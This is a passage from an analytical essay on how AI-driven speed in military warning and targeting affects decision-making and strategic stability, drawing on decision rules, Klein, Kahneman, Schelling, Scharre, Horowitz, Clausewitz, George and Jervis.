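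The model also leaves out the enemy. An opponent who sets out decoys can make the evidence drift towards the wrong threshold, so an operator who waits longer only becomes more certain of the mistake. Waiting helps against noise, but the operator needs a different kind of evidence to counter deception, such as a heat sensor to check what the camera shows.

### A rule for waiting

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A fairly simple rule applies when a commander has received a warning and could run one check before acting on it. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, F the harm from acting on a false warning, D the harm from the delay if the warning is true, and c the share of false warnings that the check catches.

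A commander who acts at once pays F if the warning is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. A commander who checks first pays D if the warning is true, and pays F only if the warning is false and the check fails to catch it. The expected cost of checking is therefore pD + (1 − p)(1 − c)F. Checking is cheaper when

pD + (1 − p)(1 − c)F < (1 − p)F,

which simplifies to

**D/F < c(1 − p)/p.**

The commander should wait when the harm from delay, divided by the harm from a mistaken attack, is below a limit that shrinks as the warning becomes more credible. With a check that catches 95% of false warnings, the limit is 0.95 when the warning is as likely true as false. When the warning is 90% likely to be true (p = 0.9), the limit is about 0.11, so the check is worth making only if delay would do less than about a ninth of the harm of a mistaken attack. If the check catches no false warnings,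 the limit is zero, which matches the earlier point about waiting without new evidence.

Overconfidence has a large effect on this limit. A commander who feels 90% sure will put the limit at 0.11. But if the commander's "90%" judgements are right only 57% of the time, like those of the officials in the survey, the limit should be about 0.72. When the relative harm of a delay lies between those two numbers, this commander will attack at once even though checking first would be better. The survey questions weren't about warnings of attack, so the numbers can't be applied directly, but the error seems likely to be in the same direction.

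The rule generously assumes that the check never dismisses a true warning, though real checks sometimes do. If the check wrongly dismisses a share d of true warnings, and each of those mistakes adds harm M, then D + dM replaces D. Suppose that missing a real threat does twice as much harm as a false alarm and the check dismisses 5% of real threats. That adds 0.10 to the left-hand side, which is nearly the whole limit at p = 0.9, before counting any harm from the delay itself.

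The rule also compares only two choices, acting at once and checking first. If the warning is very unlikely to be true, ignoring it may be best. There is also no agreed way to weigh a lost radar against a dead family, so people will often disagree about D/F. The rule is still useful for clarifying that disagreement.

### The rule in four cases

Rearranged, the rule is that the commander should check first when confidence p is below c/(c + D/F). The table applies this to four situations, with c = 0.95 and invented values for D/F.

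| Warning | Assumed D/F | Check first if p is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile closing on a ship in an empty sea | 100 | 1% |
| Mobile launcher | 0.3 | 76% |
| Fixed building | 0.01 | 99% |
| Nuclear attack | 0.1 | 90% |

If a ship's captain is warned of an incoming missile and nothing else is in the sky, firing at a false alarm wastes an interceptor or two, while a delay may lose the ship. The captain should therefore fire even if the warning is probably false. If the object could be an airliner, F includes hundreds of lives and may be about equal to D. The captain should then check whenever the warning is less than about 49% likely to be true, provided the check can finish before the missile would arrive. A three-minute radio call can't catch a false warning in a 90-second engagement, however reliable it would be with more time.

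**A mobile launcher.** Here D is mostly the risk that the launcher drives away. Suppose a ten-minute check carries a 30% chance of losing it, and hitting an innocent truck would be about as bad as letting the launcher escape. The crew should then strike if it is more than 76% sure, and check otherwise. The answer depends more on the details in this case than in the others. A second drone that can follow the launcher lowers D, so the crew can check more often. Signs that the launcher is about to fire on a city raise D greatly.

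**A fixed building.** The warehouse will almost certainly still be there tomorrow, so even a commander who is 98% sure should check. The check has to use new information, such as a current photograph. Looking up the building again in the database that flagged it won't catch an outdated entry, a problem that came up in the 2026 Iran war. But if the enemy is loading the shells onto trucks tonight, for example, the commander should treat the building as a mobile target.

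Missiles may arrive within half an hour of a nuclear warning, but launching in reply doesn't save the cities they are heading for. By waiting, a government mainly loses some of its ability to retaliate, and a country with missile submarines at sea keeps much of that ability anyway. If the warning is false, a government that launches has started a nuclear war. D can therefore be well below F, even though both are terrible.

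Real attacks are also extremely rare compared with false alarms. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real, and the sensor data are 100 times as probable in a real attack as in a false alarm. Even with evidence this strong, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%. With the same 95% check, the government should wait unless delay would do more than about nine times as much harm as launching by mistake.

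The rule is weakest for a country that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike. Its D is much larger, and an enemy who knows it will wait may be more tempted to attack, which raises p. The rule takes p as given, so it doesn't account for an opponent who plans around it. Such a country would probably do better to make its forces harder to destroy, which lowers D, than to get quicker at launching them.

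### What kind of action to delay

So far "acting" has meant a strike, but a government that receives a warning can also wake its staff, move ships, make a speech or call its allies. In RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published in June by a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning from an AI system:

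1. Can others see the response?
2. Can the government reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
3. Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
4. Does it narrow future options before the government understands what is happening?

All four are ways of estimating F in the rule. Putting extra analysts on the night shift is invisible and easy to reverse, so F is tiny and there's no reason to delay. Sending a fleet to sea is visible and may provoke a reply, and a public promise to defend an ally is very hard to take back. Phua wants governments to write procedures that separate these steps, so that a fast warning can lead to a fast internal alert without leading straight to a visible deployment.

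Phua's example is the Chinese exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Foreign governments could see the ships and aircraft but had to guess whether China was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing to attack. Better sensors would have helped them count the ships more quickly, but would have helped much less in working out which explanation was right.

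Phua also describes a case that violates sequential testing's assumption that observing a situation doesn't change it. A government that moves its forces as a precaution may cause the other side to do the same, and then treat this as confirmation of the original warning. The government's log-odds then rise towards the threshold partly because of evidence that its own actions produced.

Visibility counts against a response in Phua's list of questions, but a deployment meant to deter an attack works only if the attacker sees it. Phua accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes too risky, so the list is best read as a way of sorting responses, not as an argument for always choosing the least visible one.

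### The objection from expert intuition

The main objection to this comes from research on how experienced people decide when they have almost no time. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers had spent less than a minute on 132 of these. They had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases, and in over 80% they had recognised the situation as typical and done what usually works. A member of the team recalls, in an account on a USDA Forest Service page, that the officers denied ever having made a decision.

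One officer had led a crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than expected. The officer noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet, did not know why, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but the researchers think that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit any familiar pattern.

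Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the work, calls this recognition-primed decision making. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) describes two steps. The commander first matches the situation to a pattern learned from experience, which brings to mind the cues to watch, what should happen next, and a typical response. The commander then imagines carrying out that response, and goes ahead if it would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, and otherwise moves on to the next most typical response. Klein argues that pattern matching alone would be too risky because the first idea is sometimes flawed, and that fully comparing the options would take so long that the fire would be out of control before the commander finished.

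Klein reports that the US Army added a section on intuitive decision-making to its manual on command, and that the Swedish armed forces based their tactical planning on an adapted version of the model. If Klein is right, making an experienced officer write out three options could delay a good decision, and insisting that a good decision involves looking at alternatives starts to seem of little practical use.

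It would be a mistake to take the fire study as proof that fast decisions are good ones, though.

Klein and colleagues studied how the officers made decisions rather than whether those decisions were right, though they did find some errors of judgement. They also relied on the officers' memories of incidents that were sometimes years old.

One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, was outside the local officers' experience and took almost a week to contain. Without familiar patterns to rely on, these otherwise experienced officers slowed down. They consciously weighed options at 8 of 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. They also consulted one another and eventually called in outside experts.

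Klein's findings fit the theory of sequential testing better than they first seem to. An officer with 23 years' experience gets more information from the same smoke than a beginner does, and so reaches a high threshold of evidence in seconds. The officer also checks the response very briefly by imagining it before carrying it out. Klein's work shows that a quick decision need not be careless.

### When to trust a fast judgement

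Klein later spent several years working with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors in intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning things a person can notice that have a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

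A burning building meets the first condition, because there are usually signs before a floor gives way, and a fire officer who has attended hundreds of fires meets the second. Long-term political forecasting fails the first so badly that experts in one large study did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Feeling confident doesn't help someone tell the two situations apart. Kahneman and Klein stress that people can't sense whether an intuition comes from real skill, and that weak but consistent evidence can produce a lot of confidence.

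They class warfare with poker, as uncertain but still having cues worth learning. That is probably true of much tactical fighting, but less obviously true of everything a headquarters does. They also warn that professionals are often skilled at one part of a job and not at another. An earlier review they cite lists photo interpreters among the professions whose experts do well, and intelligence analysts among those whose experts do badly. An analyst may therefore be very good at recognising a launcher in a picture and poor at judging what the government that owns it intends.

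This gives a rough order for the four warnings. Crews can practise missile defence in simulators hundreds of times and learn the result at once, so their quick judgements should be fairly good if the exercises include airliners as well as missiles. A drone crew that hunts launchers gets some feedback, but may never find out what it hit. Intuition is seldom needed for a fixed building. Even an experienced officer who watches for nuclear attack has seen only false alarms and drills, and so can't have learned what distinguishes a real attack from a false alarm.

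Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients himself. A government that answers every suspicious exercise with its own deployment could become falsely confident in the same way, if its deployments provoke the hostility it predicted.

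Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms often beat people when the cues are only weakly predictive, mainly because algorithms apply them consistently. But they attach conditions, including a large set of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and little risk that circumstances will change. Recognising common vehicles in photographs comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but predicting whether a rival is about to start a war does not. In any war, the enemy also has a strong interest in changing the circumstances.

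They also agree on an easy way to slow a plan down, which Klein calls a premortem. Before committing to the plan, team members imagine that it has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. The leader reads out one reason first, then everyone else does the same. The exercise brings out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has settled on a plan. There is time for it in the warehouse case, where delay does almost no harm.

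## Tactical effectiveness and strategic stability

The rule for waiting takes the chance of an attack as given, but between two armed rivals, each government's readiness to attack depends partly on what it expects the other to do. A force that decides faster and fights better can therefore still leave its own country in more danger.

Tactical effectiveness is how well a force achieves its immediate aims in combat. An air force is more effective if it hits more launchers or loses fewer aircraft. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to start, widen or race toward major war. It describes a relationship, so no country can have it alone, and it can decline for both sides at once.

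Scholars use the term "strategic stability" loosely. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, no clear definition has ever emerged. In the same roundtable, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz offers a fairly strict one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He considers a situation stable when the countries involved see no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose one. Stability in this sense rules out only wars that neither government wanted.

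### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first during a crisis. Hermann, writing about Soviet-American relations, defines it as mutual confidence that both sides still have very strong reasons not to launch a major attack. The confidence must be mutual because a government with perfectly safe missiles is still in danger if its rival believes that it is frightened. Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build weapons, and is high when neither side has much reason to add or replace them quickly for fear of falling behind.

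Tactical effectiveness and strategic stability can move in opposite directions, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He supposes that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten convincing retaliation, and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs about 200 to reduce it to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. An arms race between equals can therefore make a first strike harder, and a treaty limiting both sides to 200 missiles would make a crisis more dangerous. Schelling called this picture greatly simplified and didn't offer it as a general defence of arms races.

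The last column below repeats the calculation for an attacker whose missiles hit 90% of the time.

| Defender's missiles | Attacker needs at 50% | Attacker needs at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 200 | 111 |
| 400 | 800 | 333 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 778 |

At a 50% hit rate, an attacker with as many missiles as the defender can at best barely carry out the strike. At 90%, it can do so in every row without building more missiles. A shorter targeting cycle could produce part of that increase if the defender's missiles are on trucks, because a weapon aimed at where a truck stood twenty minutes ago will usually miss.

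Software also makes the arms race harder to monitor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Satellite images can show 400 new silos, but not a software update that has made the old missiles twice as useful.

The same capability can improve a force's performance in battle and make the wider situation less stable. Suppose a country uses drones and image software to track mobile launchers, cutting the time from detection to strike from 40 minutes to 5. In a conventional war, this helps the country because fewer rockets land on its cities. But if its rival carries nuclear missiles on similar trucks, the rival's government must consider whether they would survive the first day. It may send them out of their garrisons early,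 or let junior officers launch them if they lose contact with headquarters.

Horowitz describes a similar problem at sea. Sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain might give early warning of passing missile submarines. A navy would want that warning, but the sensors could make the submarines' owner less confident in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

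Whether a device stabilizes or destabilizes a rivalry often depends on who uses it and when. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) gives the example of a reconnaissance satellite, which could mainly warn a defender or mainly find targets for an attacker. Experts who welcome the satellite for its warnings may deplore it a year later for its use in targeting. Image software could also serve either purpose.

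### The burglar and the threshold

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two sensible governments could frighten each other into war. The version in the book opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, so either may fire in self-defence.

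The incentive is easy to put in numbers. Let A be the cost to a government of a war it starts, B the cost of a war the enemy starts, and p the chance that the enemy is about to strike. If peace costs nothing, striking first costs A for certain, and waiting costs B with probability p, or pB on average. Striking looks better when pB is greater than A, which means when

**p > A/B.**

Suppose a government expects a loss of A = 60 if it strikes first and B = 100 if it waits and is attacked. The threshold is A/B = 0.6, so the government should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 0.6. Now suppose faster targeting lets a first strike destroy most of the weapons that would have hit back, so that A falls to 20 and the threshold to 0.2. A government that puts the chance of an attack at 0.3 has an expected loss of 30 from waiting. It would have waited when striking first meant a loss of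 60, but it attacks now that the loss is 20, even though the enemy's intentions have not changed.

The enemy has the same software, or will soon have it, and each government knows that the other's threshold for attacking has fallen too. Schelling set out to prove roughly that such mutual fear must keep growing until one side attacks, and found that this doesn't follow.

In Schelling's first model, each side has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, error or a misjudgement of its interests. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side's chance of a senseless attack is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable side, expecting this, attacks as well. Either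 the basic danger is large enough to justify a first strike by itself, or both sides can see that it isn't and have no further reason to worry.

The limit in this model is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise. That value is initially 0.5, so the limit is also 0.5. If speed raises the value to 0.8, the limit falls to 0.2. Two rivals who both know that the danger is 0.05 are as safe as before, but if the danger is 0.3, peace is no longer secure because the danger now exceeds the limit.

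Fear can also compound when governments are unsure whether they are under attack, and this is the case that matters for AI. Schelling observes that a warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and that for a given budget, reducing one mistake increases the other. A government that grows more worried will demand less evidence before it reacts, which in sequential testing means lowering the threshold k. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to lower k as well.

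Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose each side has a 2% chance of a mistaken attack to begin with, and adds half of whatever it believes the other's chance to be. The two settle at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths instead, they settle at 20%, which is the whole of the lowered threshold. If each matches the other's increase in full, they don't settle at all. Schelling's general condition is that the two responses, multiplied together, must come to less than one. (The response can also run the other way, since a rival who is harder to surprise makes a mistaken attack more costly.)

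The time available to check an alarm affects how strongly a government's anxiety changes its decisions. With a day to check, even an anxious government can keep demanding good evidence. If it could lose its missiles in ten minutes, it has to set its systems beforehand to act on weaker evidence.

Schelling drew the practical conclusion in *Arms and Influence* (1966), warning that technology that "puts a premium on haste in a crisis" puts a premium on war itself (quoted on Athenarium, a website of book notes). Longer extracts appear in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), whose title comes from Schelling's description of a standoff that each side expects to win by moving first and lose by being slow. Schelling was thinking of the railway mobilisations of 1914 and of bombers. Bombers that take off on a warning burn fuel and tire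 their crews, so if commanders recall them, they are less ready to fight than if they had never left. Getting ready therefore creates a deadline, and a government may attack because it can't keep its forces ready for long.

Haste also makes accidents more dangerous. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) argues that accidents don't cause wars but can trigger decisions that do. A meteor on a radar screen is harmless to a government that loses nothing by waiting an hour. It becomes dangerous when the government believes an hour's delay would be ruinous, and more so when it assumes the other side feels the same urgency.

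### A flash war

In Schelling's account, governments still make the decision themselves. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the original Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, worries about a fight that no government decided to start. In *Army of None* (2018), he argues that automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other so fast that a clash would escalate before anyone understood it. He calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010.

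That afternoon a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Other programs stopped trading because the prices looked wrong, leaving few buyers. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, losing roughly 600 of those points in five minutes, and a few shares sold for a cent.

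People still argue about the cause of the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader working from London with helping to cause it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. But the programs mostly did what their owners had programmed them to do. The trouble came from the programs acting in combination, which no owner had designed or tested.

Suppose two navies keep uncrewed patrol boats in a disputed strait. One has programmed its boats to switch on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within two kilometres, and the other has programmed its boats to fire if a targeting radar stays on them for three seconds. Each rule is defensible. One night the current carries two opposing boats within two kilometres of each other. The first navy's boat switches on its radar, and three seconds later the other boat fires. Shore batteries programmed to protect the boats then join in.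 Both admirals learn of the battle 30 seconds after it starts, and each can cite a log as evidence that the other side started it.

This would be a clear case of inadvertent escalation. Scharre stresses that rivals hide their software from each other, so neither navy could have tested the two rules together. Nobody can halt both navies the way the futures exchange halted trading during the 2010 crash. That five-second halt ended the worst of the crash. Buyers then returned, and most of the sudden loss disappeared within about twenty minutes.

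The analogy between trading programs and weapons is weaker than it looks in some respects. A trading program acts by sending a message, but a weapon has to reach its target, and people then have to reload the launcher. The boats in the strait would soon run out of missiles, and the battle could grow only if people sent more. Cyberattacks are a closer match because they need no reloading. The trading programs that stopped in 2010 made the crash worse because a market needs buyers, whereas a weapon that holds fire when its data look abnormal makes a battle smaller. Weapon designers therefore have a safe default that traders lacked, except when an incoming missile is causing the abnormal data.

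The largest difference is that the trading programs of 2010 were allowed to make the trades that did the damage, whereas governments have not allowed software to start a major war. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions about nuclear weapons. Ministers would still meet before the fight in the strait became a war.

The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because the exchanges could cancel thousands of the day's most absurd trades that evening, while the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

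Combined with Schelling's argument, this means that flash war is a serious but more limited danger. Automated systems could plausibly cause a flash *incident* that would raise each government's estimate of p within a minute. Whether war follows depends on the threshold. At 0.6 the ministers probably have time to telephone, but at 0.2, with burning boats on the screen and both fleets able to strike within the hour, they may not think they have time.

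### The case that speed stabilises

Horowitz accepts that fast conventional war could put pressure on nuclear decisions. A government that fears losing a war within hours may adopt launch on warning, firing before the enemy's missiles land, or may delegate launch authority in advance. But Horowitz also sets out the opposite case at length, and much of it is persuasive.

Faster warning can give a leader more time to deliberate. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 10 to confirm the launch, and the order to retaliate needs 5 to take effect. The head of government then has 15 minutes to decide. If software confirms the launch in 1 minute, the leader has 24, and the extra nine minutes could be used to check whether the warning is false. This works only if staff leave the extra time to the leader and don't use it to launch sooner. It also works only while the enemy's missiles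 stay the same, since a new missile that arrives in 20 minutes would leave 14 minutes to decide, even with the software.

Speed can also strengthen the defence. If air defences react quickly enough to stop most of a first salvo, the attacker faces a long war against an enemy it has failed to cripple. An attacker who expects this has little reason to hurry. Its A might rise from 60 to 90, and its threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

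According to the extracts on Isegoria, however, Schelling thought that missile defence could help or harm stability, depending partly on how much better it works against a force that a surprise attack has already disrupted. If a shield can stop 50 missiles and the rival has 500, it offers little protection unless its owner first destroys 450 of them on the ground. The rival can also see that the shield gives its owner this reason to strike first.

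The case from surprise is stronger. Cheap sensors and quick software make it hard to assemble an invasion force unseen, and they can show an anxious government that nobody is assembling one. Schelling wanted each side to be able to see for itself that the other was not preparing an attack, and even argued that a country might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. On this view, a faster and more accurate warning system in Beijing could make Washington safer, and vice versa.

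Horowitz also doubts that AI will expose nuclear forces as easily as the pessimists fear. To destroy a fleet of mobile launchers, an attacker must find them all at once, pass their locations to its weapons, and hit them after they have had time to move. Underwater drones have small batteries and poor communications, and monitoring submarine routes would take enormous numbers of sensors. The 90% in the table may be far from achievable. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superhuman AI's attempts at a disarming strike.

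This is probably right about the hardware, but the threshold depends on beliefs. A government that wrongly thinks its launchers are visible will behave much as it would if they were. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike might leave states quick to fire in a crisis.

Militaries also have reasons to be cautious. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and officers want weapons that work. An algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated data because there is no large dataset of real ones. Horowitz expects armed forces to notice this limitation. He cites a survey in which ground troops preferred air support from crewed aircraft over drones that could do the same job.

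Caution about a new technology changes over time, though, and Horowitz describes a typical cycle in three stages. At first, people trust the technology too much, and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. Eventually their trust comes to match its performance. The second stage is also dangerous, because leaders who ignore a good warning system lose the extra minutes it could give them. Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet from nuclear forces, so this is a forecast based on other technologies.

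The argument from institutional caution seems much stronger for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told officials that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. This does not show such caution, and the memorandum covers the conventional systems whose speed might put pressure on nuclear decisions.

The last argument is that uncertainty itself keeps the peace. If no general knows how the enemy's AI will behave in a clash, it is prudent to avoid clashes. In a passage about accidental war that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling similarly said that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers sit still. He applied the idea during the Berlin crisis of 1961 when, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he advised President Kennedy that any nuclear strike should aim to raise the risk for the Soviet Union and so make it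 back down. The senior defence official Paul Nitze saw a flaw in this advice: if one side uses 3 weapons, the other might use 6, the first then uses 12, and at some point somebody decides that a full first strike makes more sense.

Uncertainty about AI may restrain a government that is unsure whether it can control a clash. But Rendall and colleagues warn that if governments are unsure who is stronger, two sides could go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. In a slower crisis, leaders can also notice the danger growing and have a moment to back down, but at machine speed they might not have that chance.

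### When speed lowers the threshold

The two cases are consistent once A, B and p are treated separately. Speed is destabilising when striking first brings a real gain, when forces are vulnerable, and when signals are ambiguous.

If there is no gain from going first, A is close to B and the threshold is close to 1. Two countries with most of their missiles in submarines nobody can find are roughly in this position, so how fast their staffs work hardly matters. Planning resupply or routing ambulances faster does not change A either.

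Vulnerability raises B, which can be dangerous even when a government has little to win. A small nuclear state that attacks a large one will suffer terribly, so its A might be 80. But if it could lose every missile by waiting, and with them any means of bargaining for its survival, B might be 300. Its threshold is then about 0.27. The large state may have created this problem by getting better at finding missile trucks, even if it has no intention of attacking.

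The threshold affects the decision only when signals are ambiguous. When signals are clear, p is near 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.2 leads to the same choice as one of 0.6. Ambiguous signals put p between these extremes. Launchers leaving a garrison, for example, could mean an attack, an exercise or a precaution against the other side's precautions. Faster forces make more such movements and leave less time to ask about them.

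These conditions may well occur together. Horowitz expects the states least confident in their second-strike capability to be the most tempted by automation, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Such a state would have vulnerable missiles, a strong reason to fire them early, and an automated system interpreting the signals.

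## Strategic theorists on restraint and delay

Writers on strategy have long disagreed about the value of delay. A government that sees a rival's launchers leave their garrison, for example, can attack or wait a day and ask what they are doing. Carl von Clausewitz, Alexander George, Robert Jervis and Thomas Schelling each gave reasons for slowing a conflict down or holding back force, but their reasons differ so much that a delay that makes sense under one theorist's account may be useless under another's.

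### Clausewitz on why armies stop

In *On War*, Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought Napoleon, puzzled over why armies at war spend most of their time standing still. This seems irrational, because the two sides can't both gain from waiting. If one side will be stronger in four weeks, it should wait, but the other should attack today, so the fighting ought to continue without a break.

His main answer is that defending is easier than attacking. Suppose each army has a strength of 100, fighting on the defensive adds 50, and one army expects the other to grow to 120 within a month. If the first army attacks now, it sends 100 against 150. If it waits for the enemy to attack, it will have 150 against 120. It therefore waits, even though the enemy is growing stronger. The enemy may also wait, since it would still be attacking with 120 against 150. With these invented numbers, waiting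 is better for the first army as long as the defensive bonus is more than about 10.

Armies also stop because each commander has to guess at the other's position, and both may believe that waiting is to their advantage. A third cause is fear of danger and responsibility, which produces hesitation rather than deliberate delay.

One argument for delay is that commanders act on partly false information, and a slower war gives them more time to repair their mistakes. Time that the attacker fails to use also helps the defender, who, as Clausewitz writes in the chapter *Offence and Defence*, "reaps where he has not sowed". A side that can defend itself should therefore often let time pass.

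Clausewitz adds that in a war without pauses, passions would rise, each act would follow more closely from the last, and every action would become more dangerous. He was describing a theoretical extreme that real armies were usually too timid and too badly informed to reach. Software that finds targets around the clock removes some of these limits.

Clausewitz also writes a good deal against waiting in the same book. He observes that reports arrive one at a time and that each may unsettle a plan without suggesting a better one, so a commander can learn more and become less certain. The commander then needs *coup d'œil* (French for "glance"), the ability to see quickly a truth that others find only after long study, or never. He also needs resolution, the courage to act on that truth, which removes "the torments of doubt, and the dangers of delay". Clausewitz had seen officers who were resolute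 in junior posts lose their resolution after promotion, once they understood the consequences of a mistake.

Clausewitz's *coup d'œil* doesn't support a general preference for either slowness or haste, since a general who has it may see within a minute that the right course is to wait. Clausewitz refused to call people resolute if they never hesitated only because they never thought. He also considered the faculty more useful in tactics than in strategy, though strategy sometimes needs it. It resembles the pattern recognition that Klein found in fire officers, and probably depends on the same kind of practice.

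A harder problem is that defence may no longer be the stronger form of war. An editor's note in the English translation points out that Clausewitz wrote before long-range weapons were introduced. If an accurate first strike could cut the defensive bonus in the example from 50 to 5, the army that expects to fall behind should attack today. Clausewitz also thought that people tend to overrate an enemy's strength and therefore hold back. But a government that overrates its enemy's *readiness to attack* has a reason to strike first, by Schelling's reasoning about reciprocal fear.

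### George on the time diplomacy needs

Diplomacy works by changing an opponent's mind, and the opponent needs time to consult and reply. A new attack before the reply may change how the opponent interprets an earlier message. If this is right, a government that wants to settle a crisis has to slow its military operations, even when its forces could act faster.

George, Hall and Simons (1971), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, studied American attempts to coerce opponents in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, drew seven requirements for crisis management mainly from accounts of the Cuban missile crisis:

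1. The president authorises each military step and can change the plan as events unfold.
2. Pauses in military operations give the opponent time to assess what has happened and reply.
3. Each military step shows resolve and fits the demand the president has actually made.
4. Military steps go together with diplomatic messages and proposals.
5. The steps work, using little force and doing little damage to anything else.
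6. They don't put the opponent under pressure to escalate at once.
7. They don't look like the start of a large war.

This list includes a need for speed, because the president has to follow events closely enough to control them, and faster reporting helps with that. George wanted to slow the sequence of military actions. His timing also fits Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), who find some indication that crises are most volatile near the beginning, when neither side understands how its actions will look to the other or where the other's red lines are. A pause on the second day may therefore do more good than a longer one in the third week.

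But an opponent can misread a pause, as George's own account of the Korean War shows. In late October 1950, Chinese troops attacked American and South Korean forces in North Korea, then broke off contact for weeks. George thinks this may have been deliberate, to let Washington absorb the warning and reconsider its plan to unify Korea by force, though he allows that it may have been ordinary guerrilla practice. On November 9 the National Security Council recommended negotiating. But as the quiet continued, officials began to think China was having second thoughts or had only limited aims. General Douglas MacArthur, whose orders let him continue wherever he saw a reasonable chance of success, resumed his advance. On November 25 the Chinese attacked in full force and drove the Americans into the longest retreat in their military history.

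If George's guess is right, China's pause met the second requirement but achieved nothing. A lull can be a request to reconsider or a sign of defeat, and the Americans had reasons to prefer the second reading. George addresses this problem in his third and fourth requirements, which are that a pause has to come with a clear message and that the rest of the force has to behave consistently with it. Washington failed at this too, since it was exploring talks while its army marched towards the Chinese border.

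Many officers would reject this approach and prefer what George calls the quick, decisive strategy, which uses ample force promptly, before a war can spread or settle into attrition. That strategy worked for Israel in 1967, for example, but failed for North Korea in 1950 and for Britain, France and Israel at Suez in 1956. The choice depends partly on the aim. A government that only wants to destroy an enemy's air force gains little from pausing between raids, but one that wants the enemy to withdraw its missiles has to leave someone able and willing to order the withdrawal.

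George and colleagues also saw two drawbacks of crisis management that its admirers tend to forget. A president can run out of small, controllable steps in a long crisis, and so may have to ration them. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations may also have been tempted into conflicts that weren't worth the risk because they were confident they could keep the use of force limited.

### Jervis on misreading a rival

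In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis used what he called the spiral model to explain how two governments can become enemies without either wanting to attack. One government arms to defend itself. Its rival can't be sure of the motive, so it arms as well. The first government assumes the rival knows its intentions are peaceful, so it concludes that only a hostile state would respond this way, and arms further.

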